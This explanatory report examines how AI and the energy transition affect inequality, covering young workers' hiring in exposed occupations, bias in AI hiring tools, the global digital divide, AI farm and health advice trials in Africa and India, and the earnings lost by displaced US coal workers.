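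The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers, not because they dismissed more. Young workers left or lost their jobs less often than before, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations. This kind of loss is easy to miss because nobody announces it and the people affected never had the jobs. Much of the usual protection also does not cover it. For example, a graduate who never got a bookkeeping job cannot claim the redundancy pay that would help a dismissed bookkeeper of fifty.

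One result points to AI in particular. Using data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude to do, the researchers separated automation, in which people hand a task over to the model, from collaboration, in which they work alongside it. Youth employment fell by about 10 per cent for each additional standard deviation of automation (the standard deviation measures how widely occupations differ). Collaboration had no clear effect on young people's employment and was associated with slightly higher employment for people over 40. The fall in youth employment remained when the researchers excluded technology firms and computer jobs, or accounted for remote work and sensitivity to interest rates.

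When the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 to 9 percentage points. In a second sample it shrinks from 19 to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less well prepared, which could explain some of the gap. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so adjusting for education may also remove part of AI's effect. It isn't clear whether the adjusted or unadjusted gap is the better estimate.

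The timing also raises doubts. Exposed jobs gained about 13 points on other jobs during the pandemic, by mid-2020, and have since lost about 30. Subtracting the pandemic gain leaves about 17 points to explain. A bigger concern is that the gap appears much smaller in a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 2 per cent in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 per cent in the ADP sample. The ADP data overrepresent large firms and highly exposed occupations, so 19 per cent is a poor estimate for the whole American economy.

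Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in their summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, that estimates which allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to technical choices. They describe their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the employment gap for young workers.

A Danish study shows who adopted AI, while the American study shows only which occupations are exposed to it. Humlum and Vestergaard linked answers from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay, hours and occupation. They then compared chatbot users with non-users in the same occupation, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with workplaces that did not, before and after November 2022.

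Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 per cent more than similar non-users, but they already earned more before ChatGPT's release, and their pay moved in parallel with everyone else's afterwards. By the end of 2024, the researchers could rule out that chatbots had changed pay or hours by more than 2 per cent on average. Even daily users and people who said they saved over an hour a day showed no gain in pay.

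In Denmark, young workers' share of jobs fell in several occupations exposed to AI, much as in the United States. But it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates are consistent with an effect of at most a third of a percentage point at those workplaces. Since they made up 43 per cent of all workplaces, AI adoption could explain an overall fall of at most about 0.14 points. The actual fall was about 0.6 points, from a share of roughly 8 per cent. At least three quarters of it must therefore have had some other cause, unless AI also affects hiring at firms that have not adopted it.

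Hiring cuts made in anticipation of AI may well help explain why the American and Danish results differ. Suppose a bank stops recruiting junior analysts because its managers expect AI to do the work next year. In the American data, the missing analysts add to the gap in exposed jobs. In the Danish data, the bank may count as a workplace without AI, in which case its hiring freeze lowers hiring in the comparison group and makes AI look harmless. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would push their estimates towards zero.

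The Danish records also end earlier, in December 2024, when most chatbots still answered questions and left the work to the user. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could give a different answer for 2026. But the American gap was already large by the end of 2024, so the American data's later end date cannot explain the whole disagreement. An employer is also more likely to hire fewer clerks if it builds AI into a system that processes invoices by itself than if it encourages staff to use a chatbot.

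Meng and Chen (2026) report in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* that other studies tracking adoption also disagree. One American study found that firms hired fewer juniors after adopting AI, while another linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. In France, hiring of young people into highly exposed permanent jobs fell, but so did terminations. Measuring adoption is part of the difficulty. Some researchers infer it from job advertisements for people with AI skills, but Humlum and Vestergaard point out that this may miss firms whose staff simply use a chatbot.

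Meng and Chen's own results, updated in November 2026, partly support and partly weaken the Stanford group's case. They used public American data to compare young and older workers in exposed industries and in others. Young workers' employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent relative to the other groups, close to the payroll figure. A second source, the government's monthly household survey, showed a fall of about 12 per cent, but this estimate shrank to 2 per cent when they weighted small and large groups of workers equally.

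The same method applied to the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, long before ChatGPT, shows relative declines of about 15 and 18 per cent. Young workers in these industries evidently suffer whenever employers cut back on hiring. In those downturns, though, employment in exposed industries also fell for older workers. This time it fell by about 13 per cent for young workers and held steady or rose slightly for older ones. AI replacing beginners would probably produce this pattern, but so could firms holding on to experienced staff in an uncertain economy.

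Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment among Americans aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months in earlier years, because new graduates look for work in the summer and their unemployment peaks then. They found no unusual rise, either over time or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking did not change the result.

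This is reassuring about mass unemployment but does not contradict the payroll study. A graduate in accounting who cannot find an accounting job and works in a café is employed, so she does not raise Fairlie and Wu's unemployment rate, but the Stanford data show one fewer accountant. She loses pay and experience, and the loss could last because people learn in junior posts what they need for senior ones.

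Payroll and government data both provide fairly strong evidence that young Americans are having a harder time getting into jobs exposed to AI. The evidence that AI is the main reason is much weaker, and the Danish findings are the best reason to doubt it. The cause matters less for UN DESA's argument about exclusion than it does for economists, because a young person shut out of a first job needs help either way. But it matters a great deal for whether the problem will pass, since a hiring slump usually ends, while a technology that does beginners' work keeps improving.

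### Whether AI narrows gaps between workers

AI can also change the gaps between people who keep their jobs. The most hopeful evidence comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of customer-support agents whose company introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. New and less skilled agents improved most, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so its suggestions passed some of their methods on to beginners. Humlum and Vestergaard cite this study and other experiments as evidence that chatbots help most where people start with less expertise.

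A trial with small-business owners in Kenya had a very different result. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a randomly chosen group of the owners an AI adviser they could consult over WhatsApp. On average it made no clear difference to their businesses, but owners who had been doing well before the trial did better with it, and those who had been struggling did worse.

Differences in the work explain much of the contrast. AI seems to narrow gaps between workers when it supplies a skill that weaker workers lack, and to widen them when using it well takes a skill that only stronger workers have. A support agent deals with a limited range of problems, most of which a colleague has already solved, and the software suggests a reply while the customer waits. A shopkeeper who asks how to increase sales may get five sensible ideas, but she has to work out which one suits her street and her customers,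 then find the money to try it. If one of the ideas is to cut prices, an owner without the judgement to ignore it may lose her margin.

Both studies tested assistants that advised a person who then did the work. Newer systems can often complete the whole task. Advice on answering customers helps a beginner a lot, but only if her employer still needs her to answer them.

AI can narrow the gaps between workers in a job while widening the gap between them and the people who no longer get hired. Suppose a call centre has ten novices who each handle 10 calls a day and ten experts who each handle 20. AI raises the novices to 15 calls and leaves the experts at 20, so the experts go from being twice as productive as the novices to only a third more productive. The centre can now handle 350 calls a day instead of 300. If customers still make only 300, it needs just seven novices. A study of the remaining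 workers would show that AI had reduced inequality, but it would leave out the three novices the centre no longer hires.

The American payroll data are consistent with this. Youth employment has grown more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. Employment of experienced workers has grown faster in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. For example, software can replicate an accountant's knowledge of the tax code more easily than the ability to tell that a client is hiding something. The pattern for young workers mostly disappears after adjustment for education, so it is weak evidence at best.

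Data from Denmark show some movement in the other direction. By December 2024, chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have changed occupation, especially into IT support and office work, where people can choose their own tools and need no formal licence. There was no such effect among teachers and accountants, who need years of prior study. Those who switched moved into better-paid occupations on average, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. They may have got some of the knowledge they lacked from a chatbot. Ambitious people may also be more likely both to change jobs and to try new tools, though users had not switched more often than non-users before ChatGPT arrived.

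*When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report by Seo and Chung, finds that women use generative AI less than men, partly because they rate their own ability lower and see more risk in the tools. Housework and care also leave them less time to learn. When they do use AI, other people judge them less competent for it. A woman in an office job exposed to AI may therefore face more pressure from it than a male colleague and get less help from it.

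### Bias in hiring

AI also affects who gets hired, because employers use it to sort applications. Bjørg Sandkjær of UN DESA told reporters at the launch of the *World Social Report 2026* that AI in hiring often reproduces "biases that exist in the world today", according to Global Issues. She said this had severe implications for employment, particularly for women.

Bias can get into such a system without anyone intending it. A company might train software on the CVs of people it hired over the past ten years, most of them men. The software looks for features that successful applicants shared, and some of these will be more common among men, such as membership of a certain sports club or a career without a break for children. Deleting names and the word "female" does not remove these features. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool after its engineers found that it marked down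 CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". If managers then hire the people the software recommends, the next version learns from those decisions too, a feedback loop that Seo and Chung also describe.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington published an audit of racial and gender bias in how language models rank CVs. They took real CVs, attached names that Americans associate with Black or white men and women, and had several models rank them against real job descriptions. Because only the name differed between versions of a CV, qualifications could not explain a consistent difference in ranking. The models favoured white-associated names over Black-associated ones by a wide margin, and men's names over women's.

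Sandkjær's general point is therefore well founded, but the evidence for her emphasis on women is weaker. The models in that audit measured how closely a CV matched a job description. Later tests of chatbots, which employers can ask to choose between two candidates, have often found a preference for women's names. The direction of bias can change with the model, the instructions and the occupation, so an employer cannot assume that a system treats women the same way an earlier one did.

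Defenders of these systems rightly point out that human recruiters are biased too. In an American experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs and found that employers called back applicants with white-sounding names much more often than otherwise identical applicants with Black-sounding names. Similar experiments on sex give more mixed results, with women tending to do worse in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones. It is therefore most useful to compare a particular system with the recruiters it would replace. Software has one advantage, because an auditor can give it the same CV a thousand times under different names. Repeating that test on a recruiter would be impractical, and few recruiters could honestly say why they preferred one applicant.

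The drawback of hiring software is that many employers may use the same product. Suppose a woman applies to ten firms, with a 30 per cent chance of an interview at each. If the firms decide independently, her chance of at least one interview is about 97 per cent. If they all use the same system and it ranks her the same way each time, her chance is only 30 per cent. The firms hold as many interviews as before, so the average applicant gets just as many, but the same people are turned away everywhere. A modest bias that a woman could once get round by applying elsewhere can then keep her out of a whole occupation.

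Applicants use AI too, and employers' reaction to this may hurt people without contacts more than the software does. Chatbots produce polished CVs in seconds, so employers find it harder to tell applicants apart and are going back to personal recommendations, according to the World Economic Forum's *In the age of AI, are human connections the new hiring advantage?* (2026). A recommendation is informative because the person giving it risks their own reputation, but it also favours people whose relatives and friends already have good jobs. A migrant with the right skills but no contacts may have had a better chance when employers still gave weight to a well-written application.

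## How unequal access to AI and the internet divides countries and communities

The American and Danish employees in the studies of AI at work had computers, reliable connections and employers who could pay for software. Much of the world's population lacks at least one of these. The digital divide is the gap between people who can afford digital technology and use it well and people who cannot. AI adds to this divide because using a chatbot requires everything that using the internet does, and a few other things.

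### Six steps before AI helps

Suppose a maize farmer in western Kenya finds holes in the leaves of her crop. Before AI can help her, she needs electricity to charge a phone, a network that reaches the farm, and a phone and data plan she can afford. She also needs the skill to ask a useful question, a tool that works in her language, and a problem that the answer can solve. Even if she has everything else, the tool won't help if it recommends a pesticide that no nearby shop sells.

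If 80 per cent of people get past each of the six steps and the obstacles are unrelated, only 26 per cent get past all of them. Removing one obstacle would raise that to 33 per cent. In practice the obstacles overlap, since a village without electricity usually has a weak signal and poor schools too. If the same 20 per cent of people were blocked at every step, the other 80 per cent would get past all six, but removing any single obstacle would help nobody. A government that puts up phone masts in its poorest districts and does nothing else may therefore see little change.

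Schools in sub-Saharan Africa face several obstacles at once. In 2024, 32 per cent of rural schools there had no regular electricity and 68 per cent had no consistent internet access, according to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026). Of the region's ten-year-olds, 89 per cent could not read and understand a simple text. Voice services can help people who cannot read. In low-income countries, many more adults own a basic mobile phone than a smartphone, so a service they can phone reaches many people whom an app cannot. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes five farm-advice tools in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar that aim to make access easier by using voice.

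Language can also limit who benefits from AI. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers build and test AI in only a small fraction of them. Just over 1,000 now have the digital and social foundations for proper inclusion, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The General Assembly created this panel in 2025, but its 40 members give their own views, not the UN's. They also report that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English. Even with access to AI, speakers of these languages may get a product that is both worse and riskier.

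Even with a fast internet connection, AI tools can also fail when their training data comes from a different setting. The World Bank gives two examples. A tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because its training data reflected medical practice in rich countries. Another tool, which screens for eye disease caused by diabetes, rejected more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took because the light in their clinics differed from the light in its training pictures.

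### Most people offline have a signal

The number of people offline fell from a revised 2.3 billion in 2024 to 2.2 billion in 2025, according to *Year in Review 2025* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that compiles internet statistics. ITU estimates that mobile networks of at least 3G standard reach about 96 per cent of the world's people, leaving roughly 330 million without mobile broadband. Even if all of them are offline, almost 1.9 billion other people are offline despite having coverage, so missing coverage can explain at most 15 per cent of the total.

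People without coverage need different help from people who have coverage but stay offline. A herder in northern Chad may need a mast that no operator will build, because too few customers live nearby to pay for it. A woman in Dhaka may have coverage from three networks and stay offline because her husband keeps the family's only smartphone, because data costs too much, or because nobody has shown her anything online that she wants. More masts would not help her. UN DESA likewise observes that cost keeps people from using connections that already exist.

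*Global number of Internet users increases, but the digital divide remains* (Odendaal, 2026) reports that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with 94 per cent in high-income countries. CADE's *Global internet use reaches 6 Billion* cites ITU figures showing that 5G networks cover 4 per cent of people in low-income countries and 84 per cent in high-income ones, and that mobile data use is nearly eight times higher in wealthy countries than in poorer ones. For AI, the gap in data use matters more than the gap in 5G coverage, because a text chatbot works well enough on an older network, but someone who buys data by the megabyte will hesitate before sending five photographs of a sick plant.

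Access also differs between communities within a country. ITU estimates that 85 per cent of city dwellers worldwide are online, compared with only 58 per cent of rural people. The figures are 77 per cent for men and 71 per cent for women. The gap between men and women looks modest partly because the average includes rich countries, where the gap has almost disappeared.

Being offline also becomes a greater disadvantage as more people go online. If a ministry moves its fertiliser subsidy to an app and closes the counter at the district office, a farmer without a smartphone can no longer claim it. Counts of internet users will not show this loss because his own internet access has not changed.

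### Who builds AI and who uses it

In 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, which are groups of specialised chips that work together. China had 15 per cent and all other countries 10 per cent, according to the United Nations panel. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private firms produced 91 per cent of these models.

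Both counts have limits. The first records where the machines are but not who owns or uses them, and a hospital in Nairobi can rent computing time in Virginia. It also misses secret clusters. The second depends on what researchers consider notable, so it can leave out a small model for one African language that may matter a great deal locally. Neither limit is large enough to change the overall pattern. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together plan about $775 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to the World Bank, which is more than Argentina produces in a year.

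AI use is much less concentrated than AI production. AI reached 1.2 billion users in three years, and nearly 70 per cent of them live in developing countries, according to *The Next Great Divergence*, from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). But those countries also have most of the world's people. Low- and middle-income countries have 6.8 billion people, so if UNDP's "developing countries" are roughly the same group, about 12 per cent of their people use AI, compared with about 26 per cent elsewhere.

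The datasets that compare countries count quite different things:

| Dataset | What it counts | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, April 2025 | Internet users who have adopted ChatGPT | Nearly 25% | 0.7% in low-income countries |
| UNDP, December 2025 | People who use AI tools | Two in three in some countries | Close to 5% in many low-income countries |
| World Bank, 2026 | Formal firms, with five or more workers, that use AI | United States | Similar share |

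The first row understates the gap between whole populations because it counts only internet users. If 23 per cent of people in low-income countries are online and 0.7 per cent of those users have adopted ChatGPT, the share of the whole population is about 0.16 per cent. The same calculation for high-income countries gives 23.5 per cent, nearly 150 times as much. However, the figures cover only ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in China. This helps explain why the rate for upper-middle-income countries is only 5.8 per cent.

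UNDP's 5 per cent is about thirty times that 0.16 per cent. Part of the difference must come from other chatbots, later data and a broader definition of use, one that counts opening the assistant inside a messaging app, for example. Nobody really knows how many people in the poorest countries use AI, but they are a small minority in both estimates.

The best new evidence for 2026 is a World Bank survey of about 4,200 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Thailand and the United States. It finds that AI adoption by firms in developing countries has risen sharply to match the American rate. But a firm can count as an adopter if just one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, and the gaps are wider for more complex uses and between small and large firms. The survey also leaves out farms and unregistered businesses, where most people work in countries such as Nigeria.

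A country does not need to build AI to use it. Microsoft estimated that about 64 per cent of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61 per cent in Singapore used generative AI in late 2025, compared with about 28 per cent in the United States. It bases these estimates on activity on its own products and adjusts for people who use others. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore are small, rich and very well connected, so their high use is weak evidence that a country like Malawi could do the same.

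### The case for divergence

The United Nations panel distinguishes several stages between an invention and its economic effect. Access lets people use AI, but AI produces value only when firms and ministries adopt it, which requires data, trained staff and changes to how work is organised. Its use then spreads unevenly, which affects who becomes richer. A country can therefore fall behind even after it closes the gap in access.

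An early lead in AI can grow over time. A Dutch bank that adopts AI early lowers its costs and can spend the savings on better systems and more engineers. Its suppliers learn from its customers' questions and complaints, so the next version works better in Dutch. A bank in Burkina Faso that waits five years buys a product shaped by other banks' customers, from suppliers that have had five years to grow.

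Some of the gains from AI also leave the country that uses it. ASML holds at least 80 per cent of the world market for the most advanced chipmaking machines, as do TSMC for leading-edge chips and Nvidia for AI chip design. With so little competition, these suppliers can charge high prices. If a Ghanaian insurer saves $100,000 a year with AI but pays $40,000 of it for foreign software and computing, only $60,000 stays in Ghana. The panel warns that governments that depend on taxing wages may also lose revenue if income shifts from workers to the owners of capital.

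The threat to cheap labour is easiest to see in outsourced services. Suppose an American insurer pays $6 for each call answered by staff in Ohio and $2 for each call answered by a contractor in Manila. If software can handle the same call for 50 cents, Manila's low wages no longer give the insurer a reason to send calls there. The World Bank, though optimistic, agrees that countries with large call-centre and back-office industries already face growing pressure. Garment workers in Bangladesh are safer for now because chatbots cannot sew, but cheaper robots could threaten their jobs too.

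UNDP's *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen the gaps between countries in economic performance, people's capabilities and systems of government. The title alludes to the 19th century. UNDP writes that in 1800 most countries were poor, few had literacy above 12 per cent, and incomes barely differed between regions, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead. That overstates how equal countries were in 1800, since many economic historians find that Britain and the Netherlands were already well ahead of India and China. The comparison also leaves out colonial rule, which software companies do not exercise. It is still useful, because it shows that a technology can eventually benefit nearly everyone and yet leave a gap between countries for two centuries.

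A country that relies on foreign models and data centres also has little say over the rules that govern them, and a supplier can withdraw access. The panel cites UN trade officials who say that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main international discussions on governing AI.

So far the forecast of lost jobs goes beyond the evidence. The World Bank finds that ChatGPT has displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in poorer ones, and that employment in developing countries has grown in the sectors most exposed to AI. The panel acknowledges that most research covers rich countries, large firms and formal work. Developing countries may have seen fewer losses because they have been slow to adopt AI, in which case the losses may only be delayed.

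### The case for catching up

The World Bank starts from the fact that poor countries have too few doctors, teachers, agronomists and capable officials, and that training them takes a generation. A child in Munich with an AI tutor can also get good teachers and private lessons, while for a child in a village in northern Ghana, the tutor may be the only individual help they get. The same tool can therefore be worth more in the poorer place, if it works there.

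The World Bank gives the example of Rori, a mathematics tutor that works by text message on basic phones. Pupils in Ghana used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months and gained nearly a year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each. The "year of learning" is converted from test scores. Where pupils normally learn little in a year, it is a smaller gain than it sounds, though still remarkable for the price. In a randomised trial across 40 Kenyan health facilities, mothers with access to a chatbot called PROMPTS learned more about health and sought care more often for themselves and their children.

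These tools require little of what pessimists say poor countries lack. None of the countries had to build a leading model, and users did not need fast internet. The Bank advises most governments to adopt existing tools and adapt them to local languages and conditions, leaving frontier models to the few that can afford to build them.

AI is also spreading faster than earlier inventions. Poorer countries waited about 80 years for the steam engine, 40 for electricity and 20 for computers and the internet. Within six months of ChatGPT's launch, middle-income countries generated half of its traffic. This comparison slightly overstates AI's speed, since people could open ChatGPT on phones and networks that had taken decades to spread. It also applies less to low-income countries, where hardly anyone used ChatGPT.

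The shortage of expertise affects more people in farming than in any other field. The usual guideline is one public adviser for every 500 to 2,000 rural inhabitants, yet an adviser in India serves about 5,000 farmers and one in Nigeria may serve up to 10,000. In-person advice can cost $30 to $35 per farmer a year, group video sessions about $3.50, and automated phone services as little as 15 cents. A recorded message cannot replace an adviser's inspection of a crop, but most farmers would otherwise get no advice.

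The World Bank also reports that users of Virtual Agronomist, an AI adviser in seven African countries, harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who did not use it. But farmers chose whether to join, and, as the Bank points out, keen, well-equipped farmers are likely to harvest more with or without an app. Confident but wrong chatbot advice on pesticide doses can ruin a crop or poison a family, and advice that is right for Kenya's Rift Valley can be wrong for the plains of Bihar.

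The World Bank's launch statement, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), suggests that developing countries could do in a decade what might otherwise take a century, if governments act swiftly to close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions. Governments have been trying to close those gaps for decades, so this condition is hard to meet.

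There is also little evidence on how well AI works in health care. Only 0.2 per cent of articles on the subject measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. The UN panel's examples suggest that results vary with access to treatment. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease and saved the sight of thousands, but it worked alongside an existing network of clinics that could treat them. A diagnosis is much less useful to people who live a two-day journey from the nearest eye surgeon.

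### A forecast for farmers in Telangana

A trial in the Indian state of Telangana shows how good information can help farmers, and which farmers it helps. Farmers there have to decide how much land to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. An early monsoon means a long season, which makes it profitable to plant more land and choose more valuable crops. Some farmers in the area expected the rains up to four weeks earlier than others.

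J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* describes how researchers randomly divided 250 villages into three groups in 2022. In 100 villages, 497 households received a forecast in early May, roughly 40 days before the rains. In 50 villages, 248 households were offered crop insurance instead, to compare the forecast with a more familiar policy. The other 100 villages, with 495 households, got neither. Germany's Potsdam Institute forecast that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, which was about average. When tested against the previous fifty years, its method was right about 73 per cent of the time.

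Farmers who received the forecast moved their expectations 27 per cent closer to the predicted date than those in the comparison villages. What they did next depended on what they had believed before:

| What the farmer had expected | What the forecast meant | Land planted | Change in farm profit (imprecise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early monsoon | A shorter season than expected | Down 22% | Down $341 |
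| An average monsoon | No news | No change | No change |
| A late monsoon | A longer season than expected | Up 21% | Up $493 |

The two groups changed the amount of land they farmed in opposite directions, so the average change could hide the forecast's effect. Profit fell in the first group, but those farmers avoided spending money on a season that would not repay it, and there are signs that more of them ran a business outside farming. Across all the farmers who received the forecast, food consumption per person rose by 7 per cent. Severe floods that year made the results for harvests and profits less clear, so the evidence for the changes in planting is stronger.

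This appears to be the study behind the World Bank's example of an "AI weather forecasting system" in Telangana. J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials, does not call the forecast AI, and the Potsdam scientists published their method in 2016. The trial therefore shows that farmers act on a credible forecast, whether or not it comes from AI. Researchers also delivered the forecast to households, so the trial does not show how many farmers would have received and understood it on their own.

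India's government has since tried this on a much larger scale, texting monsoon forecasts made with AI to about 38 million farmers in 2025. The messages cost less than half a cent per farmer, according to the Innovation Commission (2025) at the University of Chicago, or under $190,000 in all. That low cost explains the World Bank's enthusiasm, though it excludes the cost of making the forecasts. If even one farmer in a thousand gained $10, the gains would be twice the cost of the messages.

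*Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India*, by PxD, a non-profit that helped send the forecasts, describes a randomised comparison in the state of Odisha. Farmers in 57 district subdivisions received a voice call as well as a text, and farmers in 61 others received only the text. The comparison can show whether a voice call helps people who struggle to read, since reading the message is one of the steps where people drop out. Both groups received the forecast, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the forecast itself.

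Chatbots that answer a farmer's own questions have not yet been shown to work in a comparable trial. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate et al., 2025) describes a trial of one called Farmer.Chat with about 3,000 farmers in 600 Kenyan villages, due to end in March 2027. Half the villages get the app, and half of each group also see a short film meant to raise farmers' ambitions. A second trial, *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*, covers 317 villages and runs until December 2027. The Kenyan team installs the app on farmers' phones and helps them phrase questions, so a good result would not show how farmers with no smartphone and no one to help them would fare.

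### What would tell the two cases apart

Both sides could be right, because one is mostly concerned with services and the other with relative income. If AI added 1.5 per cent a year to output in rich countries and 0.5 per cent in poor ones, after twenty years poor countries would be about 10 per cent richer than they would have been without AI. Their clinics and schools might be much better, but rich countries would have pulled a further 22 per cent ahead. The World Bank itself expects AI to raise productivity much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if exposure and adoption stay as they are.

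Employment in outsourced services will probably give the earliest sign of whether AI is widening the gap between countries. If call-centre jobs in the Philippines shrink for several years and displaced workers do not find similar pay, that would support the pessimists' account of how the gap grows. They would lose their best example if the centres handled more complicated work with the same staff. Household surveys could provide a second sign by asking the same question everywhere about the use of AI for work or study, since the number of people who have ever tried a chatbot is a poor measure of that use.

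The farm trials are relevant to the optimistic case, but their average result will matter less than who benefits. Among Kenyan business owners who consulted an AI adviser, the stronger ones gained and the weaker ones lost, which is a warning for farming. If AI advice raises harvests for farmers with two hectares and a bank account but not for those with half a hectare and no savings, it will widen inequality within villages even as it narrows the gap between countries.

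Open-weight models are the optimists' best answer to the concentration of AI in two countries. Developers publish the numerical values these models have learned, so anyone with suitable hardware can download a model, adapt it to a local language and use it without sending sensitive data abroad. The developer cannot later withdraw the downloaded copy. The United Nations panel recognises these advantages but warns that users can remove the safeguards and that developers can neither see nor stop misuse.

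Cheap open models may close some gaps but not others, because they help whoever provides an AI service far more than they help someone who has to buy a phone to use it. Suppose a farmer asks 100 questions a year and an open model cuts the cost of each answer from 1 cent to a tenth of a cent. If her smartphone costs $20 for each year it lasts and her data costs $24 a year, her yearly cost falls from $45 to $44.10, and she is no more likely to get online than before. For a state that answers as many questions for each of 7 million farmers over basic phones, as Odisha's advice service might, the same change cuts the bill from $7 million to $700,000.

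The supply of open models is not guaranteed either. The share of notable new models that developers release openly has fallen steadily since 2020, according to the World Bank. The things to watch are how far the best open model lags behind the best closed one in languages such as Hausa and Amharic, and whether local organisations can afford the computers and engineers to run it. If the lag stays at a few months, poorer countries can build good services without owning the most advanced models. If it grows to several years, or companies stop publishing their models, those countries will have to rent from the few suppliers that the UN panel is worried about.

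## How the shift to renewable energy creates losers

A growing share of electricity comes from wind and solar power. So far the shift has created more jobs than it has destroyed, and it has brought electric light to many homes that the grid does not reach. But UN DESA wants governments to help workers and communities that depend on fossil fuels, with retraining, other jobs and social assistance, according to Global Issues. They need help because the new jobs often go to other people, and because households do not share the costs of cleaner energy equally.

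### More jobs, but not for the same people

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand, counted 76 million energy jobs in 2024. They divide as follows, according to the IEA's *World Energy Employment 2025* (2025):

| Type of work | Jobs in 2024 (millions) |
|---|---|
| Coal supply | 6.1 |
| Oil and gas supply | 12.4 |
| Power stations that burn fossil fuels | about 3.7 |
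| Low-emissions power, such as solar, wind and nuclear | about 10.5 |
| Power grids and storage | 8.5 |
| Bioenergy, hydrogen and nuclear fuel | 2.3 |
| Vehicles and their batteries | 17.5 |
| Energy efficiency, including heat pumps | 14.3 |
| Critical minerals | 0.8 |

The two approximate figures are based on the IEA's finding that low-emissions power generation supports nearly three times as many jobs as fossil generation. Whether clean energy employs more people than fossil fuels depends on how one classifies grids, cars and insulation. Without them, fossil fuels account for about 22 million jobs and clean energy for about 13 million. An earlier IEA count, which split some 67 million jobs between the two, had slightly more in clean energy (34.8 million) than in fossil fuels (32.6 million). The 2025 edition covers more kinds of work, so the difference between the two counts does not show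 a trend.

Coal supply jobs grew by 8 per cent worldwide between 2019 and 2024, although they fell by 20 per cent in advanced economies. About 5.3 million of the 6.1 million coal supply jobs are in China, India and the rest of Asia and the Pacific. Most of the coal jobs that the transition threatens therefore still exist, and they are in countries with weaker social protection than those where miners have already lost their work.

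In 2024, advanced economies added 125,000 jobs in the power sector and lost 50,000 in fossil fuel supply, but the net gain of 75,000 doesn't show whether any laid-off miners got the new jobs. Distance is one obstacle, because solar factories can be built almost anywhere, not just near coal deposits, and China has 80 per cent of the world's solar manufacturing jobs. Skills are another obstacle. With some retraining, about two-thirds of oil and gas workers and about half of workers connected to fossil fuel power could move readily into other energy work, but the share is smaller among coal miners.

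The new job may also pay less or not last. Oil, gas and nuclear power pay the most in the energy sector, and in 2025 wages rose by 3.7 per cent in oil and gas but by only 0.8 per cent in renewables. Nearly a third of power generation jobs are in construction. A solar farm may employ several hundred people during construction and a dozen afterwards, so a miner who waits two years for the project to start may be out of work again a year later.

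Energy companies are short of electricians, pipefitters and line workers, and current AI does little of that manual work. These trades could suit some of the young people who now struggle to find a first office job. They will help fewer young women than young men unless recruitment changes, because women hold less than 5 per cent of the sector's technical and vocational jobs.

### What a lost coal job costs

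The most detailed evidence on workers' losses comes from the United States, where coal mining employment peaked at about 99,000 in 2011 and then fell by more than half in ten years. *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal* (Colmer, Krause and colleagues, 2025) uses tax and census records to compare about 29,500 people who worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011 with similar people among about 123,000 other full-time workers.

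Between 2012 and 2019, the coal workers lost the equivalent of 1.6 years of their earlier pay relative to the comparison group. They spent about a third of a year more without any earnings, and earned 17 per cent less in the years they worked. The lower pay accounts for 1.3 years of the loss, and the extra time without earnings accounts for the rest. At a typical 2011 wage of $92,000, the total loss is nearly $150,000 per worker.

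These average losses cover everyone who had worked in coal throughout those five years, including people who kept their jobs. Those who stayed in the industry earned 12 to 16 per cent less a year than comparable workers, and those who left earned about 30 per cent less in the years they worked. Moving to another region or industry did little to recover the loss. Coal workers also received more disability insurance, which suggests that a programme for people too ill to work partly served as support for people with no suitable job.

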